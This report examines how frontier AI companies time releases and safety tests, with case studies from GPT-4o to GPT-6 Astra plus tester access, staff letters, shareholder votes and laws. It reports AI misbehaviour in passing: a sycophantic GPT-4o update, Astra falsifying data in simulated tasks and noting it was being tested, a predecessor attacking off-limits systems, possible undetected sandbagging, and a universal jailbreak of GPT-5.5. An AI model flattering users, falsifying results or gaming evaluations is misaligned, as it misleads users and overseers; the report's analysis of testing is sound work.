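One company's example may also influence others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Other companies could also copy the weaker version, as Karnofsky hopes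 they will.

Karnofsky also wrote in February that he did not believe a policy like this would make any frontier company slow down significantly by itself. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to improve its protections against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It did so alone, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Karnofsky thought the old promise might require a pause of several years, so his prediction may still hold for delays much longer than six weeks.

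## AI releases that were hurried, delayed or withheld

A company's releases show whether it keeps the promises in its safety policy when a launch date is close. About ten releases since 2023 have enough of a public record to compare. The records range from company admissions and sworn testimony to anonymous remarks and unproven allegations in lawsuits.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its testers had about six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Some of that time was spent making the model safer rather than testing it, but the length still mattered. Someone who worked on the tests recalled that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, a lawsuit against OpenAI.

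OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people told the newspaper, anonymously because they feared retaliation, that some of the safety team had felt pressured to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had chosen. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

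A representative of the testing team, also anonymous, gave a milder account, saying that the timing had been "squeezed" but a week was long enough to finish the tests. The team had rehearsed and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. The representative said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson said on the record that the company "didn't cut corners". The accounts agree on most facts and differ mainly on whether a week was enough.

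In April, the team and OpenAI's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result would then disrupt the company much less, because it could keep its launch date and change the model. But the plan protected the public only if a week was long enough for testers to find a problem and for reviewers to recognise it.

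According to OpenAI's system card, outside red teamers began work in early March, about ten weeks before launch. This and the account of a one-week test can both be true because they describe different tests. The red teamers mainly explored the model's new ability to listen and speak, and OpenAI gave them versions that produced speech in all four phases of their work. The tests for catastrophic risks mostly covered text and images. The team planned to start these tests "the moment we have the model", so they had to fit them between receiving a nearly finished model and the launch.

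The two kinds of test also had different deadlines. OpenAI launched GPT-4 Omni's text and image features in May but held back the new voice mode, and red teaming continued until late June. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that continuing safety tests had delayed the voice mode until the autumn.

OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4o's voice feature but hurried the tests on another part of the model. The voice tests found that on rare occasions the model imitated the user's own voice unprompted, so OpenAI added a filter that ends the conversation when this happens. An early version refused to identify people by their voices in 83% of the cases where it should have refused, compared with 98% for the version OpenAI deployed.

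There was some reason to treat them differently. GPT-4o was about as good as its predecessor at English text and code, so new dangers in those areas were less likely, and staff expected it to pass. In the simple testing-time model, a lower chance of a flaw justifies a shorter test. But OpenAI did not publish the system card until 8 August, almost three months after launch, so users could not judge that reasoning when they started using the model.

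### Whether Google's event set the date

Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its competing Gemini model on 14 May. It also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The complaint cites no document or witness for either claim. Google did hold its event on 14 May, and the Washington Post's sources agree that OpenAI's leaders set the date, but neither fact shows why they chose it.

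Some of the complaint's quotations seem to be about other events. It applies a tester's remark that short testing was "reckless" to GPT-4o, while City AM attributes it to someone who was testing OpenAI's models in April 2025. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission concerned an update that OpenAI released about four weeks after the plaintiff's suicide attempt in March 2025. These slips are a reason to wait for better evidence on the claim about the launch date, though they don't disprove it.

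More time for the hurried tests might not have prevented the harm alleged in the lawsuit. The plaintiff says that GPT-4o encouraged his religious delusions over weeks of conversation. The hurried tests measured catastrophic risks, such as the model's ability to help make a biological weapon, so OpenAI would probably have needed a different kind of test to learn how the model treats someone in a mental health crisis.

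The complaint also summarises sworn testimony from Musk's lawsuit about other decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that Altman decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's Deployment Safety Board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that he lied to her about a model's safety review. Sworn testimony carries more weight than an allegation, but this summary comes from lawyers who are suing Altman, and it does not mention pressure from a rival or an investor. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes the broader allegation that OpenAI released ChatGPT carelessly because it wanted to win the AI race.

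### o3 and the case for faster tests

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers only days, sometimes less than a week, to test its new models. According to City AM, some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as models helping with biological weapons. The report linked the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI responded that it still prioritised safety and used automated tools and tests of nearly final models.

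This defence is partly right. If testers find flaws at a steady rate, as in the simple model, a week of testing finds as many flaws as six months only if the tests work 26 times as fast. Automated question sets can easily be that much faster than people. Testers also know more than they did in 2022, and can quickly check for an ability that GPT-4's testers took two months to discover. But automation helps much less in finding dangers nobody has thought of yet. And testing a nearly final model saves time only if the last changes don't alter its behaviour.

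Testing times have not steadily shrunk. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release, and SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its November 2026 launch. Neither figure is directly comparable with the o3 report, because OpenAI may give some testers much more time than others.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but published no model card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe this as an apparent breach of promises Google made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published a report. It published a short model card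 in mid-April.

Google also did not answer when asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that companies which can't even keep their promises on transparency are "clearly releasing models too quickly". But a late report doesn't prove that the testing was short, because a company may finish its tests and then give the write-up a low priority. The delay between launch and publication was much longer for GPT-4o's system card than for Gemini's model card, although outside testers had worked on GPT-4o for months.

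Late publication still matters because it prevents outsiders from finding gaps in the tests before people start using the model. It was also common at the time. Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and that critics found Meta's safety report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail.

### When users liked a flawed update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o that flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past the company's checks, making this one of the best-documented mistakes of its kind.

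The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because the data was favourable, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

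The user data was a particularly poor check on this flaw. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It then relied on users' reactions to judge the result, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass.

OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, a rival or an investor in its account. The commercial pressure may have come through the data, since people who like a product tend to keep using it. Running the same user trial for longer might only have made the company more confident.

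OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. This quick repair supports the argument that companies can learn from real use, but the release was hardly gradual. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the rollout took only two days. OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

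### Flaws that outsiders found in Grok and GPT-5.5

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) says that SpaceX, which owns xAI, reportedly warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that it could lose access to markets because of the investigations.

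This is useful evidence that a flaw can cost investors money. It only weakly suggests that testing was hurried, because the public doesn't know how long xAI tested the feature or whether anyone objected. The company may have tested it and chosen to make it permissive.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, and found a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request the institute tried. Its experts needed only six hours to find it. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, according to The Decoder.

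OpenAI says its own outside red teamers confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. It had also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The final safeguards may well have worked, but the team that had broken the earlier version never got to test them. A short delay might have been enough to fix the configuration and repeat the six-hour attack. Nothing in the public record shows why OpenAI did not wait.

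### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Sixteen days before GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar hacking abilities, but declined to sell it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare. It gave access to 12 founding organisations and roughly 40 operators of critical infrastructure, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

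Some people doubted that safety was the real reason. Pouladian (2026) argues in *The Compute Confession* that Anthropic mainly lacked the hardware to serve the model widely. Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, compared the company's message to announcing a bomb and then selling bomb shelters, and called this kind of approach "fear-based marketing". OpenAI drew similar suspicion in 2019 when it called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. The claim brought the company enormous attention, and according to The Decoder, two students matched the model's performance within months.

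In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the safety argument for restricting the model because of the flaws it had found.

These explanations can all be true together. If Anthropic could serve only a few customers anyway, restricting access cost it little. It could choose customers who would use the model well and also pay a high price. Claude Fast reports that partners paid five times as much for Mythos as for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos therefore shows that Anthropic will restrict a model when doing so costs it fairly little, but not what it would do if a restriction threatened most of its revenue.

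Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later, on 9 June, according to mythos.one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable models to offer Mythos-level abilities more widely. But the defenders' head start had already shrunk in April, when GPT-5.5 went on sale with only its safeguards to keep criminals from using it for hacking.

### Anthropic's unreleased Model 2

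In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Anthropic gave up little by withholding it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, for longer independent tasks and for generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell, and it was not slowing development in general.

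Model 2 could still misbehave inside the company. Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of the model because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models' abilities. Model 2 is better seen as an unreleased research tool than as a product that Anthropic gave up for safety.

### The slowdown before GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 was more costly. It began after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI had a second reason to slow down when it found that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity risk.

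| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Disclosed the break-in and paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused Astra work that lacked stronger security |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and announced limits on access to its strongest hacking abilities |
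| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access planned within days |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says Astra's delay may be the first public case of a frontier developer holding back a model because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also shut down another unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in.

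OpenAI had never announced a launch date for Astra, so the length of the delay is unknown. It released the model less than four weeks after its first warning about it. OpenAI held back a large training run for longer, but that run was for future versions, so the pause will have affected later models more than Astra.

OpenAI spent much of the time on security rather than testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company isolated its training systems from the internet and extended automated monitoring to many more of them. OpenAI also strengthened Astra's safeguards. The finished model refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted a model to attack off-limits systems instead of doing its task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of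 the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI.

These figures compare two different models, not Astra before and after the delay, so they can't show what the extra weeks achieved. Some of the improvement came from changes to OpenAI's training methods, which the company may have planned anyway. Six days after launch, OpenAI expanded the explanation of its tests' limits in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

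Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for slowing down but criticises it for improvising Astra's protections instead of having written standards ready. A company that has to design safeguards after its model is finished will feel more pressure from each week of delay than one that prepared them in advance.

### What restraint cost and what it brought in

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring needed extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used, an expense that will continue for as long as it runs. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' rapid releases. At release, Astra led on several difficult tests, but on one widely followed index it scored five points below Claude Fable 5.1 and no higher than Sol (Willison, 2026).

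The slowdown also had commercial benefits. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing failure, and a second one could have driven away business customers and led regulators to act. The company told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It was also preparing to list its shares, and a reputation for control helps persuade investors that a company won't cause a disaster.

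Anthropic was also preparing for a listing, but that same week it loosened its models' restrictions, after customers complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, the new versions intervened 85% less often on medical or biology questions, and about 60% less often on cybersecurity for some users.

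Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean weaker protection, since a more precise filter can block fewer harmless requests and still stop the dangerous ones. But the contrast fits the simple model, in which an approaching listing can make a company more or less cautious. OpenAI was responding to a serious recent failure, and Anthropic to unhappy customers.

Investors may reward a short delay. Anthropic's shares jumped in November when it postponed a model by six weeks to improve security. If that reaction is typical, delays of this length are a poor test of whether a company would sacrifice profit for safety.

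### The cases side by side

| Case | Time and access for testing | Pressure present | Who decided | What emerged later | Company's reply | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | About six months | Little on record | OpenAI | Some dangerous abilities took two months to find | – | Press summaries, one anonymous tester |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | One week for catastrophic risks; months for voice | Fixed date; alleged race with Google | OpenAI's leaders | Lawsuits over harm to users | Stressful, but no corners cut | Anonymous staff on both sides, system card; the motive is only an allegation |
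| o3, 2025 | Days for some testers | Competition, according to press | OpenAI | No known link to a particular flaw | Automated tests are faster | Anonymous testers, second-hand |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Not disclosed at launch | Competition, according to critics | Google | Model card about three weeks late | Tested before release | Named critics and an official statement |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Automated tests, expert checks, small user trial | Favourable user data | OpenAI | Flattery; withdrawal within days | "The wrong call" | Detailed admission |
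| Grok images, 2025–26 | Unknown | Unknown | xAI | Official investigations | Restricted the feature | Public events; filing reported second-hand |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | UK institute broke the safeguards but couldn't check the repair | Similar rival model just announced | OpenAI | No public check of the final safeguards by the institute | Its own red teamers confirmed the repair | Named government testers |
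| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Outside tests, then restricted access | Customer demand; possibly scarce hardware | Anthropic | Public version after nine weeks | Industry needed time to prepare | Company statements; motives disputed |
| Model 2, 2026 | Internal tests that no longer measured its progress | None known | Anthropic | Heavy internal use | Routine research model | Company's own report |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Weeks of added security and testing | Recent break-in, rivals, planned listing | OpenAI | Monitors could miss deliberate underperformance | Safeguards sufficient for release | Detailed, but mostly from OpenAI |

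### Leaked haste and advertised caution

The public hears about hurried tests mainly when unhappy employees talk to journalists, and about delays mainly when companies announce them. It seldom hears about ordinary releases. The mix of known cases therefore depends heavily on who had a reason to speak.

Suppose developers hurry the tests on 20 releases and delay another 20 for safety. If half of the hurried cases leak and companies announce three-quarters of the delays, the public hears of 10 hurried releases and 15 delayed ones. Delays then look more common than hurried tests, although the two are equally common. If companies stopped the leaks, the public would hear of no hurried releases, even if testing had not improved.

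Companies also keep some delays private. OpenAI's safety committee formally requested two delays, and the public learned of them only because the committee's chair had to testify in a lawsuit. A company may keep quiet about a delay to avoid revealing its plans or admitting that a model had a serious flaw.

Testers can say how many days they had, but may have to guess why leaders chose the release date. Leaders know the reason, but would seldom benefit from admitting that a rival's launch mattered more than another week of tests. Staff who lost an argument over testing are more likely to talk to journalists than staff who thought the tests were fine.

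For the same reasons, these cases are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI appears most often among the hurried releases, but it has also had more public departures and a trial that forced its directors to testify. There is almost no public record of xAI's testing, which could reflect either fewer problems or fewer leaks. The best remedy is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's wish to complain or boast. When outside testers routinely publish the date they received a model, as METR and SecureBio did, the public can compare uneventful releases with troubled ones.

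### Rivals close by, investors in the background

Several of the hurried releases came close to a rival's launch, but frontier developers launch so many models that this often happens by chance. If four rivals each released a major model every two months, at random times, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one had done so in the 16 days before any given date, so the gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5 is not surprising. The chance of a rival launching on the following day would be only about 6%, so the timing of GPT-4o is more suggestive of a deliberate choice. Even if OpenAI wanted to launch before Google, it may have believed when it chose the date that the tests could be finished in time.

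Companies can sometimes delay a release even when they have a close rival. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public when OpenAI was only weeks behind, and OpenAI slowed down in August even though Anthropic did not. Both companies had other strong models to sell in the meantime, and neither delay is known to have lasted more than a few months. The same delay would be much harder for a startup still waiting for its first successful model.

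Evidence of investor pressure is weaker. In none of these cases does a document or testimony show an investor asking for a shorter test or an earlier launch. Tech Justice Law treats the rise in OpenAI's value, from $86 billion in January 2024 to $300 billion in March 2025, as the reward for launching GPT-4o early. But OpenAI released many other products in those 14 months, and investors were paying more for AI companies generally.

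Investors may have influenced a release even if there is no record of them making a request. A chief executive can know without being told that a successful launch will raise the price of the next funding round. The withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that a company can also make a commercially convenient mistake without pressure from an investor or a rival. OpenAI's staff released the update because they trusted data showing that users were happy over a warning from their own testers.

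## What testers, employees and investors report

Leaks and lawsuits cover only a few releases. Outside testers have also published test dates, employees have signed letters, and investors have cast votes. This evidence comes from many more people, but it is less useful for explaining the timing of any one launch.

### How long outside testers get

The blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists testing times that companies and testers disclosed between 2023 and April 2026. Its author used an AI model to gather them and checked some of the results. The table shows part of that list and adds two later models, GPT-6 Astra (from OpenAI's system card) and GPT-6.2 Astra (from SecureBio's report).

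| Model | Released | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
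| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days |

The time testers get with models has not followed a single trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days to three weeks, then fell to two. The UK institute got less time with Anthropic's models, while SecureBio's time with OpenAI's models more than doubled. The testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks may well be right about their own work, but Axios did not report how many testers it asked or how it chose them. Testers also have an interest in asking for more time and access.

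None of these periods reached 20 working days, the minimum appropriate for most such tests under the European Union's code of practice. GPT-5 came closest, since METR first received a version 20 working days before launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also concludes that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before a release. But many companies don't disclose how long testers had, so the typical period could be shorter or longer than those in the table.

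*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious flaws and seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. This is plausible, but it is based on earlier research and discussions with experts. No known experiment has given similar teams different amounts of time with the same model and compared what they found.

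Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule.

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, two of them with fast access. That was enough for 30,000 runs of one simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 ordinary runs, whereas its predecessor had done so in 36 runs out of 100. But across Apollo's tests, 41% to 51% of Astra's samples included a remark that it was being tested, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Another 30,000 runs would have added little, and Apollo probably needed time to build tests that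 Astra would not recognise.

Longer testing has drawbacks besides the delay. Charnock and colleagues note that company staff have to supervise it, and that the model may change so much in 20 working days that the results no longer apply to the version users get.

### Who controls the testers' findings

Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing times, limited access and expensive tests all seemed "downstream" of testers' dependence on the companies' goodwill. Companies often control publication as well. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that legally allowed OpenAI to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

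OpenAI says it supports testers in publishing their work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Checking accuracy can prevent honest mistakes, but it also gives the company more opportunity to dispute findings it dislikes.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases of testers working inside AI companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved, and there were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

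In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), published two months later, reports that tensions had already arisen over publishing the findings, and that limited time and information cast doubt on how strong those findings could be.

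### What a signature reveals

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. A copy of the signatory list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and Fortune (2026) later put it at more than 1,300.

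These signatures should not be read as complaints about hurried testing. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Its signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and people in such positions help decide when models launch. According to the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI also endorsed the effort. Recruiters, sales staff and a content producer signed as well, and they may not know how long their company tests a model.

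An employee who thinks their own company tests thoroughly could still sign because they fear a careless rival or worry about what AI will be able to do in two years. The signatures do show that many employees want a way for companies to slow down together. This fits the models in which each developer would prefer a slower race but won't slow down alone. But the signatories are self-selected, so the signatures don't show what share of employees agree.

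About a quarter of the first-day signatories were anonymous, even though some of their bosses had signed openly. Some may have feared trouble at work, and others may just have wanted to keep their names off a public list.

No known survey of AI company staff has published results on whether anyone had pressed them to shorten a test. Surveys of machine-learning researchers about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can't show this, because most of those researchers would not have seen a frontier model's launch from inside the company.

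The closest attempt is an anonymous survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their companies respond. AIWI does not appear to have published any results. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies. This protects respondents but makes the survey unlikely to show which companies face the most pressure to release.

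### What venture funds check

In December 2023, Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported on the ten largest venture funds investing in generative AI and two start-up accelerators. Three of the 12 publicly mentioned considering responsible technology when they invest. Only one said it checked for human rights problems before investing, and only one helped the companies it had invested in with responsible technology.

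The review was about human rights, so a fund that ignored them could still have questioned companies closely about dangerous capabilities. It is also three years old, and no comparable later survey is known. Adekoya (2025) reviewed public information on four leading American venture firms and found few explicit policies on AI safety. Where a firm had no policy, Adekoya inferred its position from blog posts and press releases, which may not reflect what its partners ask in private. Two of the firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, had also backed Safe Superintelligence, a company whose stated mission is to develop superintelligence safely.

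In November 2023, a nonprofit called Responsible Innovation Labs published voluntary commitments on responsible AI, which about 35 venture firms signed. One of the commitments was to audit and test products for safety. No known public follow-up shows whether any of the firms made a start-up test for longer, or refused to invest in one because its testing was poor.

### What shareholders vote for

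Shareholders in listed companies leave a clearer record because their votes are public. Alphabet's shareholders voted on four proposals about AI in June 2026, and all four failed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of company filings, estimates how the votes would have gone without Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and give the founders control of the company.

| Company and year | Proposal | Support | Estimate without Class B |
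|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Put AI oversight in a board committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | 10.2% | – |
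| Meta, 2026 | One vote per share | 26.5% | – |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | 21% | No such shares |

The Meta figures come from *Meta AGM Results*, and the Microsoft figure from Fortune (2024).

The estimate assumes that all 8.36 billion Class B votes went against each shareholder proposal. The best-supported AI proposal received 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes, which is roughly 38% of the about 4.01 billion votes left when Class B is excluded. The founders' control therefore probably decided the vote on equal voting rights, but not the votes on AI, which would have failed anyway. The result at Microsoft, where no founder holds a majority of votes, supports this conclusion. Still, large funds might campaign harder for such proposals at Alphabet if the proposals could pass.

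Shareholder support for AI proposals has barely changed. The Alphabet proposal on AI data received 12.3% of the vote in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reported that shareholders rejected three proposals on AI risks at that year's meeting.

A shareholder proposal can get weak support after the company has made a small concession. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which met once that year, and then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight.

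Counting votes can understate how often shareholders raise a subject, because some proposals never reach a vote. Amazon's shareholders rejected all eight independent proposals in 2025, including one on AI practices, according to GeekWire. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* reports that Amazon tried to keep seven resolutions off the ballot in 2026 and that none of them went to a vote.

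The shareholders who filed the AI proposals in the table did not ask any company to test its models for longer. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* describes the AI data proposal, which is for a yearly report on the risks to the company and to public welfare. A shareholder could vote against that because they trust Alphabet's safety work, think reports are useless, or want faster launches. The low vote doesn't show which reason applied, but it does show that shareholders have put little formal pressure on these companies in either direction.

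### What safety ratings measure

People who can't observe the testing might consult a rating. The best-known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

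Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In risk assessment, the area closest to testing, the top three all received a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead. Its indicators include tests for dangerous abilities, how hard testers tried to draw those abilities out, trials with human participants, and outside testing before release.

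These are sensible things to grade, but the experts depend largely on what companies reveal. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. They include whether the company engaged with the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, neither of which makes a model's tests more likely to find a flaw.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. If answering had nothing to do with rank, this split would happen by chance once in 126 times. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, so the pattern doesn't prove the ranking is wrong. But it means a secretive company with thorough tests would probably score badly.

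In an earlier survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether the version of their latest flagship model they released was the one that had gone through the final safety tests. OpenAI answered yes, explaining that it had tested an earlier version and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. OpenAI did not say in its answer whether human testers had also repeated their attacks on the final version.

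The 2026 index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's first place in risk assessment does not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face weeks later. Other scorecards have similar limits. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' risk management mainly from published documents, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index explicitly grades disclosure.

A rating of testing depth would need to measure results. Raters could count the serious flaws that outsiders find in each model soon after launch and check whether the company already knew about them. Popular models attract more people looking for flaws, so the raters would have to give the same team the same amount of time with every model.

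## Laws, agreements and insurance that could lengthen AI testing

Ratings and shareholder votes have given developers little reason to test for longer. A government can do more by setting a minimum testing time, requiring particular tests, making failures more expensive or forcing companies to publish what testing they did. None of the main measures adopted or proposed so far sets a fixed waiting time before a model is released to the public.

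| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Time | Tests | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | No minimum | Whatever the company's own policy promises | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | No minimum | Whatever the company's own policy promises | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Enforceable since August | Code suggests 20 working days for most tests | Required, usually with outside evaluators under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
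| US testing agreements | Widened in May | No minimum | Government tests before and after release | None announced |
| US executive order | Signed in June | Government may have up to a month | Classified tests | None; voluntary |
| White House Accord | Signed in September | No minimum | Internal checks and outside audits | None |
| Amodei's proposal | Not law | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next | Government or licensed testers | Power to block a model |

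### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

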